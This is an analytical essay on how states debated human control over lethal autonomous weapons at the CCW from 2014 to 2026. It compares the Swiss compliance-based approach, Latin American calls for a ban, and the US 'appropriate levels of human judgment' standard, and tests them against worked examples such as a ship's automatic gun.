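In 2014 Ireland said that human control must be effective and not just nominal, and in 2015 it called meaningful human control "critical" to the discussion. It also asked whether a machine that learns might learn something its makers never intended. Austria later raised the same concern when it asked states to keep reassessing weapons already in use.

Members of the European Parliament had already gone further than either government. In 2014 they called on the EU's member states to ban weapons that carry out strikes without human intervention, according to *Keeping Control* (2017), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. None of the 14 states on Wareham's list of ban supporters in April 2016 was an EU member.

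### New Zealand, Sweden and South Korea

New Zealand's representative told the first meeting that he could not yet give a detailed national position, though he agreed that human control would be a key subject. By 2016 his government's position was that states must retain human control over the critical functions of weapons, "whether it is understood as meaningful, appropriate or effective". Accepting all three words was useful to anyone seeking a compromise, since the United States could accept "appropriate" and the campaign could accept "meaningful". But New Zealand did not say whether the three words required the same amount of control, which made its position less useful for deciding whether the operator of a particular weapon had enough.

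In both 2014 and 2015, Sweden made the more concrete demand that people must continue to make targeting decisions, and added that accountability must always remain with humans. It said in 2014 that IHL effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for the time being, because machines could not make the subjective judgements the law requires, but that technology might overcome this. If machines learned to make those judgements, Sweden would need another reason to keep people in charge of targeting, such as accountability or ethics. In 2015 it declined to say whether LAWS in general were lawful, because nobody had defined them or knew whether they would exist.

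South Korea was the most hesitant of these supporters. Wareham listed it among the states interested in meaningful human control in 2015, but it said that countries needed common understandings before any ban and that a prompt decision would be premature. It had earlier warned against restricting peaceful robots and pointed out that military robots can protect soldiers and clear explosives. South Korea was also drafting an ethics charter on robotics, with a code of conduct for developing, manufacturing and using robots. This suggests that it took the ethical problem seriously, although the code concerned robots in general rather than their use in attacks.

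### Switzerland starts from the law

Switzerland's first statements were much like those of the other supporters. In May 2014 it said that nobody wanted a battlefield on which machines decide who lives and who dies, and asked what could constitute meaningful human control. It also called existing IHL a "non-negotiable starting point", which became the basis of its later position.

In 2015 it called meaningful human control "an ethical not legal issue", according to Wareham, and said that words such as "meaningful", "effective", "adequate" and "appropriate" had "no meaning by themselves". It recommended that delegates discuss control in relation to a clearly identified goal.

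The kind of human control needed depends on the goal. If the goal is to be able to punish someone for an unlawful attack, it may be enough that a named officer authorised the mission and understood the risks. If the goal is to protect civilians, somebody may need to look at the target area shortly before the weapon strikes, or the machine may need to be extremely good at recognising civilians. But if the goal is that no person should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill him, even a machine that never makes a mistake would not meet it. A diplomat who asks only for "meaningful" control has not said which of these arrangements she wants. Governments with different goals could support the same vague phrase, but they would have to choose between those goals if they ever drafted a treaty.

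Switzerland set out its alternative in a working paper for the 2016 meeting, *Towards a "compliance-based" approach to LAWS*. It starts from existing law. As Acheson summarises it, IHL and human rights law govern how states develop and use these weapons, and international criminal law covers individual responsibility.

Switzerland's paper defines LAWS as weapons "capable of carrying out tasks governed by IHL" in place of a human, wholly or in part. These tasks include verifying before an attack that the target is a military objective and estimating the harm to civilians. The paper is mainly concerned with the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Because IHL also protects civilian property, Switzerland spoke of the "use of force" and questioned whether the word "lethal" was necessary.

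The paper then considers whether a machine could carry out these tasks lawfully. It concludes that, given the robotics and artificial intelligence of the time, it was difficult to conceive of a weapon that could reliably meet every obligation of IHL "without any human control in the use of force". Switzerland therefore arrives at human control as something states need in order to obey the law, whereas Norway had put it into the definition.

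Switzerland considered it premature to say which weapons were unacceptable or to adopt a ban. It proposed a working definition that "corresponds to where we are in this debate".

The Swiss and Norwegian definitions differ in how they treat an artillery system whose software picks out tanks from a video feed while an officer checks each one and approves every shot. The written Swiss definition seems to cover this system because the software helps identify targets, a task governed by IHL, while Norway's excludes it because the officer has real control. A ban on everything in the Swiss category would therefore prohibit weapons that hardly anyone objected to, but Switzerland meant the category only to show which weapons needed examination. Switzerland was not entirely consistent about how broad the category was. In the debate on definitions, it described LAWS as weapons in which the machine determines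 the target and fires "without human interaction", which would exclude the artillery system.

Several governments with different aims welcomed the Swiss proposal. New Zealand endorsed it while insisting on human control. Ireland saw merit in the working definition. Canada, which did not think a ban was the best approach at that point, praised the "value and utility" of focusing on compliance and linked this to weapons reviews. Russia had declined to offer a definition of its own and asked what meaningful human control meant, but it called the Swiss definition "interesting" and recommended that delegates discuss it. These endorsements committed the governments to little, because every government at the meeting accepted that it had to comply with IHL and the paper did not yet require any of them to give up a weapon.

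Writing in Reaching Critical Will's daily newsletter during the meeting, Acheson drew a stronger conclusion from the paper than Switzerland did. She read its sentence about the state of robotics as agreement that human control was necessary, and argued for prohibiting weapons that lacked it. The paper did make some human control a practical necessity in 2016, but for a technical reason that better machines could remove.

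foraus, a Swiss think tank, objected that IHL dates from a time when artificial intelligence was science fiction and does not provide for a robot that goes rogue. It gave the example of a sniper on the roof of a school full of children, where nobody knows what a robot would do. Switzerland could reply that the rule on proportionality already covers this attack, and that a state may not use a weapon that cannot apply the rule. This reply works if people can discover the defect in advance. In 2015 Switzerland had told states to test whether an autonomous weapon acts predictably and complies with IHL, and not to field it otherwise. New Zealand raised a practical doubt about this kind of check when it asked in 2016 whether states had the technical knowledge to establish that a breach of IHL had occurred.

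### The Netherlands and Switzerland since 2016

Switzerland and the Netherlands continued to work together after the informal meetings. At the Review Conference in December 2016, Switzerland spoke on behalf of the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden and four other states (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference*). In 2017 the Dutch and the Swiss submitted a joint paper on weapons reviews to the new GGE, and Switzerland submitted its own paper on the compliance-based approach.

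The review that the Netherlands had promised was due in 2021. Since then, the country has been most visible in the talks as chair of the GGE, a role the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch took on in 2024. A chair has to find wording that every delegation can accept, so his drafts are not a guide to what his government wants.

Switzerland has moved further from its 2016 position. A 2017 motion in the Swiss Parliament proposed an international ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions fully autonomously. The ban would have excluded remotely piloted drones and vehicles that steer themselves but do not fire by themselves. According to Swissinfo's *Poll*, the Federal Council, the country's executive, rejected calls for a ban that year. It first wanted to clarify which kinds of autonomy were "desirable", "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a distinction Switzerland had declined to draw in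 Geneva.

In 2015 Switzerland hoped for "practical results" such as best practices for weapons reviews. A later joint submission to the GGE, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2022), described these reviews as useful but insufficient, and said that voluntary measures could not replace international rules.

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs set out a fuller position in *Views of Switzerland on "lethal autonomous weapons systems"* (2024). Switzerland now supports an international instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. It wants to prohibit weapons that are too unreliable or unpredictable to carry out their operator's intention, weapons whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires, and any others that cannot be used lawfully. For the remaining autonomous weapons, it wants states to accept positive obligations to uphold human control, along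 with limits on how the weapons function and where they may be used.

This proposal still reflects the compliance-based approach. Each prohibition covers weapons that fail a test of lawful use, and the lack of meaningful human control is not a separate ground for prohibition. But Switzerland gives control a much larger place than it did in 2015. It calls for an international framework to ensure "a sufficient degree of and a type of human control", which people could exercise throughout a weapon's life and especially in the targeting cycle. Switzerland's earlier objection to "meaningful" could also be made to "sufficient", but this time the document states a goal of ensuring that people can comply with the law and remain responsible for their decisions.

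In November 2025 the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs still called, on its website, for a prohibition under the CCW of weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably predict. Switzerland had helped to lead the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, but it maintained that no forum was better placed than the CCW to deal with the main questions. It had also stressed that the GGE should formulate the elements of an instrument by 2026. Switzerland had a detailed proposal for a treaty, but the CCW's parties failed that November to agree on a negotiating mandate.

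## Latin American states: from human control to a call for a ban

In May 2014 only two Latin American governments, Ecuador and Cuba, asked the CCW to ban autonomous weapons. Brazil, Argentina and Mexico spoke about keeping people in control of them. By the end of the April 2016 meeting, Mexico, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica and Nicaragua also supported a ban, and half the states on the campaign's list of supporters were Latin American. The list did not include Brazil, Argentina or Colombia. In 2013 Argentina had addressed the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of all 33 states in the Latin American and Caribbean group, but in the CCW the governments spoke individually and disagreed.

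### Brazil, Argentina and Mexico start from control

At the first meeting, Brazil said that ethical and moral standards require "meaningful supervision" for the taking of a life, according to Wareham's summary. Supervision is a looser term than control, since a supervisor may only watch the machine and step in when something looks wrong. The summary does not record Brazil saying whether that would be enough. Brazil also called the Martens clause a "keystone" of IHL. This argument for human control did not require a new treaty, since the clause already applied.

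The next day Brazil's ambassador, Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, chaired the session on ethics and described the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction as "fundamental". The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Brazil did not oppose all armed robots, although taking that law literally would require it to.

Over the next two years Brazil mostly asked questions, some of them difficult for governments that relied on weapons reviews. In 2015 it asked the legal experts to assume that a state had built an autonomous weapon, and asked whether different countries, or even different parts of the same army, would develop different benchmarks for military advantage and proportionality. For example, two allies might program their weapons to weigh the destruction of a bridge against the people likely to be near it, one with a limit of two expected civilian deaths and the other with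 a limit of ten. Each state's reviewers could approve its own weapon, and the same attack would go ahead or not depending on whose weapon it was. Human commanders also differ, but a program applies the same limit in every attack. In 2016 Brazil added that Additional Protocol I, the source of the duty to review weapons, seemed to be written for actions by human beings, and it questioned how relevant the protocol was to machines.

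On the last day of the 2014 meeting, Argentina said that the scope of the discussion was hard to settle because the systems did not exist, and that it was therefore of "paramount importance" to focus on meaningful human control. This reasoning is sensible because officers could already describe what they needed to know and do before an attack, whatever systems were later developed. Argentina also wanted transparency, including about weapons reviews, and warned of unpredictable consequences.

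Mexico was among the states that stressed meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions in 2014, but it already doubted that autonomous weapons could ever be lawful. It said they would have the power to decide "in an arbitrary fashion" on life and death. In its closing remarks, it spoke of a feeling that they could not comply with IHL, particularly the rule of distinction. In 2015, Wareham reports, Mexico said it believed fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet the principles of humanitarian and human rights law. It still asked for more discussion of meaningful human control and of autonomy in critical functions.

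### Why Ecuador and Cuba needed the phrase less

Ecuador made the first national statement of the 2014 meeting. It said that assigning fundamental decisions about life and death to autonomous weapons was unacceptable, asked who would be responsible for war crimes, and proposed a protocol prohibiting the weapons' design and use. It called the protocol on blinding lasers an "excellent example". On the last day, Cuba asked for a legally binding framework to prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone used them. It wanted the money invested in them to be spent for the benefit of humankind.

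A government that wants to ban a whole class of weapons does not have to decide how much human control is enough for the weapons it would permit. Its treaty can define the banned weapons by what they do. In 2015 Cuba defined them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention" to carry out their tasks. This definition does not use the word "meaningful". Some supporters of a ban also had a tactical reason to be wary of the phrase "meaningful human control". Pakistan, for example, feared that other governments would offer human control as a substitute for a prohibition.

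A government could want a ban and still use the phrase "meaningful human control". Wareham counted Ecuador among the states interested in the concept in 2015, the same week Ecuador again called for a ban. Ecuador could present the lack of such control as the problem with the weapons and a ban as the solution.

Cuba's position became more detailed in 2016. It said that a human controller had to oversee targeting and attack and stay in the loop for both decisions. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons but distinguished them from semi-autonomous ones. Wareham reports that Cuba thought semi-autonomous weapons needed a different analysis and deserved regulation but "not necessarily prohibition".

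This distinction makes a ban easier to defend, because the ban would not cover every missile with a guidance computer. It also brings back the question of how much human control to require, which a ban had allowed Cuba to avoid. A semi-autonomous weapon might propose a target and wait for an officer to approve it. To regulate that weapon, states would need a standard of human control, whatever they called it, to decide what the officer must know, how long she must have and whether she may approve forty targets in an hour.

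### Chile, Colombia and Bolivia in 2015

Three Latin American governments stated their views on autonomous weapons for the first time at the second meeting, and each proposed something different.

On the first day, Chile rejected the idea that a machine might choose who lives and dies, and proposed that the CCW add a protocol on autonomous weapons. It had also submitted a paper, which Reaching Critical Will lists as *LAWS, Human Rights and Ethics*. Chile's ambassador, Marta Maurás, chaired the session on human rights and ethics, and said at the end that the question seemed to be "not can we do it, but should we do it?" Chile had not yet endorsed a ban, and Wareham did not count its proposal as a call for one. A protocol can prohibit a weapon, as the one on blinding lasers does, or restrict its use, as the one on incendiary weapons does.

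On the last day, Colombia proposed multilateral regulation to maintain human control at all times and to ensure that no machine makes decisions about life and death. The second part is nearly a ban, because it would prohibit states from using any weapon that chooses which people to attack. Colombia still spoke of regulation, and the campaign left Colombia off its list.

In a late statement that Friday, Bolivia explicitly called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that states should not delegate the right to life, and it doubted that humanitarian and human rights law could deal with the problems the weapons posed. Colombia had much the same objection to the weapons but described the remedy as control rather than prohibition.

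### Four governments endorse a ban in April 2016

On the opening Monday of the third meeting, Costa Rica said that states should prohibit the weapons before anyone built them, as they had done with blinding lasers. On Wednesday Mexico announced that it favoured negotiating a legally binding, pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. On Thursday Chile endorsed a ban during the session on human rights and ethics, which Maurás again chaired, and its representative told the campaigners to "put us on the list". Wareham also counts Nicaragua among the governments that called for a ban during the meeting, but her account of the sessions does not include its reasons.

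| Meeting | States calling for a ban | Latin American states among them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | Cuba, Ecuador |
| April 2015 | 8 | Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador |
| April 2016 | 14 | Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico, Nicaragua |

The other seven names on the list in 2016 were Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined by the Review Conference that December, bringing the list to 19 members, 12 of them Latin American. Brazil and Colombia joined later.

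The campaign's list is good evidence of which governments wanted to be known as supporters of a ban, but weaker evidence that they wanted the same treaty. Ecuador had asked in 2014 for a prohibition on design and use, whereas Algeria's 2016 proposal also covered acquisition, development, testing, deployment and transfer. None of the fourteen states on the list was a permanent member of the Security Council, and one opponent could block a ban in a body that works by consensus.

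Mexico argued for acting early on the grounds that a ban would be preventive, "since the weapons still do not exist". Argentina had also noted in 2014 that the weapons did not exist, and concluded that delegates should concentrate on human control. The two conclusions are compatible. No state would have to give up existing weapons, which is a good reason to negotiate a ban early. But the drafters would have to describe weapons that nobody had seen, and Argentina's focus on human control offered a way to do so.

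Argentina did not speak in 2016 until the delegates had agreed on their recommendations. It then said that key principles of IHL were "seriously compromised" and that a lack of human control could lead to misuse of the weapon, especially where nobody was accountable. This warning was stronger than the one it gave in 2014, but Argentina still did not call for a ban.

### Life, dignity and accountability

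Latin American delegates gave three main reasons for their positions, and not all of them lead to a ban.

The most widely shared argument concerned accountability. In 2014 Ecuador asked who would answer for war crimes, and in 2015 Cuba asked how a court such as the International Criminal Court could establish responsibility. This is difficult because a commander may not have intended or foreseen what the machine did. However, a state could make the commander who launches an autonomous weapon legally responsible for whatever it attacks. That might be unfair to the commander, but someone would be accountable. On its own, this argument supports strict rules on responsibility as much as a prohibition.

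Human rights law forbids the arbitrary taking of life, and Mexico said that autonomous weapons would decide arbitrarily. This argument faces a legal difficulty in armed conflict, because the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that IHL then determines which killings count as arbitrary. If a machine attacked only lawful targets and kept civilian harm proportionate, its attacks would be hard to call arbitrary in that sense. The argument is much stronger for policing, where IHL does not apply. Bolivia avoided part of the difficulty by objecting to delegating the right to life at all, an objection that does not depend on how accurate the machine is.

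Costa Rica gave the clearest argument from dignity. It said that machines should not be entitled to make decisions on the life and death of human beings because they are amoral and do not die. If the remark about dying means that whoever kills must also be at risk, it applies equally to armed drones, whose pilots can be safe on another continent, and the delegates had agreed that drones were not their subject. The remark about morality is more persuasive. A person who decides to kill can understand what she is doing and may refuse, whereas a machine can do neither, however good its sensors become.

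In 2015 Canada objected to this whole line of thought by asking about the dignity of people whose lives such weapons might save. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle. A defender of Costa Rica's view has to say either that this will never happen, which is a prediction about technology, or that people should keep the decision even if more civilians die. The second answer is consistent but hard to explain to the families of the additional people killed. Costa Rica's argument also covers only weapons that attack people, so it gives no reason to prohibit a system that shoots down missiles.

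Pablo Kalmanovitz, a Colombian academic who addressed the 2016 session on ethics, made a different argument. Wareham reports that he called the risks "tremendous, unforeseeable" and thought it might therefore be "morally decent" to ban the weapons in advance. This argument for caution depends on how little people know about the risks, so it would weaken if experience showed that they were small.

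The emphasis on human rights also affected where Latin American governments wanted to hold the talks. Brazil said in 2014 that work in the CCW should not prevent the Human Rights Council from acting. Mexico made a similar point in 2015, and in 2016 it said that negotiations on a ban "should not necessarily be done through CCW". The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a protocol there might not cover policing. A different forum could also avoid the consensus rule, although Wareham does not record Mexico giving that reason. Mexico's remark was mild, but it suggested that states might pursue a ban elsewhere if one were vetoed in the CCW.

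### Is a duty of control the same as a ban?

In 2015 Chile rejected machines that decide who lives and dies, and in 2016 it wanted to prohibit them. It is unclear how much its position had changed. The campaign regarded the demands for meaningful human control and for a ban as two ways of stating the same policy, since Wareham had written that the result would be the same.

The claim follows if fully autonomous weapons are defined as Human Rights Watch (2016) described them, as weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". A ban on using them and a duty to keep meaningful human control over every attack then both forbid any attack in which a weapon selects and engages a target without such control, as long as the two rules use the same words.

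Under Cuba's 2015 definition, a ban on autonomous weapons could forbid some weapons that a duty to keep meaningful human control would allow. For example, the definition appears to cover a warship's defensive gun that, once activated, can select and shoot down incoming missiles without further human intervention. Yet many people would say that the officer who switched it on had meaningful control if she chose the sector, checked that there were no aircraft nearby and kept her hand on the switch for the few minutes the gun was active.

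The duty of control would also forbid some attacks that the ban does not cover, such as those in which an operator approves whatever strike a computer proposes. Because a person has intervened, the weapon falls outside Cuba's definition. Cuba's proposal to regulate semi-autonomous weapons separately could close this gap.

Even if states adopt Human Rights Watch's definition, a duty of control over attacks also differs from the campaign's proposed ban in scope. The ban would cover development and production as well as use, while the duty applies only once there is an attack. For example, a sentry gun might have a switch with two settings, one that makes it ask a guard for permission to fire and one that lets it fire by itself. An army that never uses the second setting keeps control over every attack. But it still owns a weapon that can operate without control, and a neighbouring country cannot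 see which setting is on. A ban on building the gun would make that country safer, if the treaty had a way of checking compliance.

A general duty of control would require more of governments than a ban in other respects. A state with no autonomous weapons can comply with a ban by not buying any, but under the duty it would have to make sure that its soldiers had the time, training and information to control the weapons it already owned.

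Article 36, the NGO that introduced the phrase, distinguished meaningful human control from a ban. Its 2015 statement to the general debate, *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons*, told governments to start from the need for meaningful human control over individual attacks and then draw the boundaries of the necessary prohibitions. On this view, a ban is one of the rules that states derive from the principle of control. Later that week, the NGO added that the concept offered guidance for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons but was not a framework for developing them. It evidently saw the danger that a government would accept the principle, declare its new weapon to be under meaningful control and continue developing it.

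The campaign's claim is therefore correct about the use of weapons that states define by their lack of meaningful human control. But a ban written that way has the same weakness as Norway's definition, so a government that found "meaningful human control" too vague to define a duty could object to the ban for the same reason.

### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

Chile endorsed a ban in 2016, and two years later it joined Austria and Brazil in proposing a treaty that would impose a duty of control. Human Rights Watch (2018), a founder of the campaign for a ban, supported a mandate for negotiations on such a treaty to begin in 2019. Both were therefore willing to pursue their aim whether it was worded as a ban or as a duty of control.

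Latin American governments later wrote many of the proposals for new law. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), cites a June 2021 paper in which Brazil, Chile and Mexico set out elements of a framework leading to a binding instrument. Argentina and other states (2022) then asked the GGE to acknowledge that the human element is central to the use of force. Nine of the sponsors were Latin American, including Ecuador, which had wanted a ban since 2014, and Uruguay, which had not spoken in the opening debate at any of the three informal meetings.

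In February 2023 governments from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and issued a communiqué calling for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. This was more flexible than the pre-emptive ban called for in 2016, and close to Cuba's suggestion that year that states forbid some weapons outright and set conditions for others. The communiqué gave governments such as Colombia, which had spoken of regulation, and Bolivia, which had spoken of a ban, a common text to support. Later in 2023 Brazil (2023) voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and referred to the work of the CCW's expert group when it explained its vote.

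Brazil has since become a leader of the effort to start negotiations inside the CCW. It delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties, with the support of three observer states. The group said it was ready to negotiate on the basis of the "rolling text", the draft elements of an instrument that the GGE's chair had been revising since 2024. Twelve of the 39 were Latin American: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Argentina, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, all of which had been on the campaign's list by the end of 2016, did not join. This does not prove that they opposed negotiations, since a government may decline to join a statement because it finds the draft too weak.

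In 2014, Brazil asked only for "meaningful supervision". At the UN in 2025, it said that the use of force must always be subject to "meaningful human control and oversight", and that nobody can delegate accountability for life and death to algorithms. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the elements drafted by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

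The following month Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing a mandate for a new protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that an expert group open to all states would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft that year. The negotiators were to build on the elements agreed in September, and the proposal itself listed no prohibitions. Mexico had said in 2016 that the talks need not take place in the CCW, but it was now asking the CCW to hold them.

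Midway through the week of the Review Conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. After Russia objected, however, the talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that the parties would spend the next two years drafting an instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Brazil, Mexico and Panama had asked for a draft protocol within one year.

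## The United States and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, eighteen months before the first Geneva meeting. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" became the main alternative to "meaningful human control". Many Latin American governments wanted new law to keep people in charge of weapons, but American delegates thought states could do this under existing law, through sound domestic procedures.

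### What the directive requires

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify which levels are appropriate. Its more concrete requirements concern reliability. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions from a person. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. If engineers change the software after the initial tests, they must check that the safety features still work.

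How closely officials examine a weapon depends on its intended use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, go through the ordinary procurement process. The same process applies to autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base under human supervision against very fast or very numerous attacks, if they do not select humans as targets. It also covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

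Any other use needs approval from the Pentagon's heads of policy and acquisition and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. They must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Each time, they check that its design allows appropriate human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed it. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the check on human judgment and all the others except the legal review, though the general policy on human judgment still applies.

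The directive also covers lost communications, which Paul Scharre raised with the delegates in 2014. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets. Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), his annotated edition of the later version.

Michael Meier, who delivered the American opening statements, made clear in 2015 that the directive was not a moratorium. He said it "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS (Meier, 2015, *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*). If the three officials agreed, the United States could build a weapon that searched for people and attacked them without an operator's approval. The United States had promised only to consider such weapons carefully before building them, while Germany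 had promised not to acquire them.

### The objection to "meaningful human control"

At the May 2014 meeting, the American delegation said that machines do not make decisions and that "meaningful human control" did not capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon. On this view, a missile that steers towards a radar is carrying out decisions that its designers, its testers and the officer who launched it have already made, so looking only at the last few seconds overlooks most of the human work. Israel made a similar argument.

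In 2015 the US delegation added that "meaningful human control" could be ambiguous or read too narrowly. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, called the phrase "subjective" and therefore hard to understand. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use and is "not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target".

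The complaint that "meaningful human control" is subjective is weak, because "appropriate" is no easier to measure than "meaningful". Two officers who disagree about whether an operator has meaningful control will probably also disagree about whether she exercises an appropriate level of judgment. The complaint that the term is too narrow is stronger, but it does not quite fit what campaigners were asking for. Richard Moyes of the NGO Article 36 included predictable and reliable technology in his 2016 list of the elements of meaningful control, and engineers largely settle those qualities long before an attack.

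Campaigners agreed that people should make careful decisions early on, but did not accept that these could replace control over the attack itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) said its members wanted people to keep control of target selection and of "every individual attack or use of force". In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the campaigners complained that the United States had not made clear how much judgment it would require for an individual attack. This was the most important gap in the American position, because a government can describe much human activity around a weapon without saying whether anyone must consider the particular people it is about to hit.

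The delegation also wanted to keep existing weapons out of the discussion. Meier said in 2016 that drones, homing torpedoes and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, were not LAWS. The ICRC, by contrast, was concerned in April 2016 about any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2014 it had wanted governments to study the critical functions of their existing weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, likewise lists Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx naval gun as weapons with autonomous functions that can, in some conditions, select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot.

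The United States had a practical reason to exclude existing weapons, since the mandate referred to "emerging technologies" and no state wanted its air defences considered for a ban. But the exclusion also removed the best evidence about human control from the debate. The United States itself later used Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot to explain what "appropriate" meant.

### Explaining the phrase

On 12 April 2016 the U.S. Delegation to the CCW gave a three-page statement on what it meant by "appropriate levels of human judgment" and how its policy made such judgment possible. It said the policy applied to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "including potential LAWS". Norway used the term LAWS very differently. It defined LAWS by their lack of meaningful human control, so no LAWS could meet its standard, whereas the United States thought a LAWS might allow all the human judgment a situation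 called for.

The United States explained the term more fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the expert group that followed the informal meetings. The paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level may vary with the weapon, the kind of war and the place, and even between functions of one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. Phalanx, for example, can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

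The United States then distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over a weapon. It argued that an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the machine recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation may also improve judgment, because an operator who no longer has to aim has more time to understand what is happening around her. The paper even gives a case in which taking control away from a person serves her intentions. An American fighter jet can take over from its pilot when it is about to hit the ground, and hand control back once the danger has passed.

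The jet is a good example of why more manual control is not always better. But it is a poor guide to targeting, because every pilot obviously wants to avoid hitting the ground. It is often unclear whether a truck near a village is a military target, and a machine cannot carry out a commander's intention about that truck if the commander has never formed one.

The button example supports the American case less than it first appears to, because both sides thought that the operator was not doing enough. Roff and Moyes had used almost the same example in 2016 to show an operator without meaningful control, whereas the United States said that she has it but lacks judgment. The United States was using "control" to mean the ability to operate the machine, but the campaigners had added "meaningful" so that the term would include understanding and thought.

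### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Suppose a warship with a Phalanx gun is patrolling near a hostile coast. If an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun can hit it from two kilometres away, the crew has less than seven seconds once the missile is in range. A sailor can hardly identify the missile, ask permission and fire in that time, so the captain switches the gun to automatic. It will then fire at anything whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, while an officer watches the screen and can turn the gun off.

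People make decisions at several points, and the two standards lead to different questions about them.

| Stage | Who decides what | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers choose which speeds and courses count as a threat, and officials approve the gun | Have testers shown that it works as expected, and can a trained sailor understand it? | Is the technology predictable and reliable? |
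| Switching on | The captain decides whether the danger justifies automatic mode | Is it sensible to rely on the gun in this place? | Does she know what else is in the area? |
| Firing | The gun picks an object and fires, and the officer may stop it | Is this a task that a machine does better? | Can a person judge and act in time to affect this attack? |
| Afterwards | Commanders examine what happened | Did the crew use the gun with care and within the law? | Can someone be held to account? |

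The directive allows this weapon to go through the ordinary approval process because it defends a crewed ship under supervision and does not target people. Most supporters of meaningful human control would probably accept it as well, at least for a few minutes in an area the captain knows to be empty of other aircraft. But they would have to decide what counts as an individual attack. Nobody has much control over each burst of fire, but if the attack is the ship's whole defence against one raid, the captain controls it, because she started it knowing roughly what the gun would fire at.

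Suppose that the ship sails into a busy strait and the captain leaves the gun on for three days. On the second day, a friendly aircraft with a damaged radio descends steeply towards the ship. The 2018 American paper mentions that Patriot batteries have accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. It concludes from studies of such accidents that failures often come from operator error, which better training could prevent.

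By Moyes's list, the captain no longer has meaningful control, because her information is out of date and the watching officer has only seconds to correct it. The American standard is less definite. The directive requires the weapon to finish its attacks in the time the commander intended, and the gun meets that requirement if she intended three days. The directive also requires her to use the weapon with appropriate care. An American lawyer could well say that she has not done so, but would be relying on a personal view of what is careful, because the phrase sets no limit on how old the captain's judgment may be.

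If the navy puts the same gun on a boat without a crew, the exemption for crewed ships no longer applies, and senior Pentagon officials have to approve the weapon twice. In this respect, the directive is stricter about the uncrewed boat than about the three days in the strait, even though the captain's control may be worse in the strait. The directive sorts weapons by purpose, which officials can judge in advance, and leaves much about their use to commanders.

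### Does judgment require less?

The American standard is stricter than a bare requirement of control in the case of the operator who presses a button without thinking. The two standards probably give the same result for the gun in its first few minutes. They differ when a weapon operates for a long time or over a wide area, because "judgment" then permits less control at the moment of attack.

In the 2018 paper, the United States called the directive's wording "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. It put the second "decisions" in quotation marks to reconcile the statement with its 2014 view that machines do not make decisions. It gave the example of an autonomous weapon that may attack only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Since the whole complex is a military objective, using the weapon there would resemble firing artillery at it.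 Another weapon might attack only objects that emit a radar signal found on military equipment and not among civilian objects. In both cases a person has judged what kind of thing or place to attack, but nobody has to look at the individual target.

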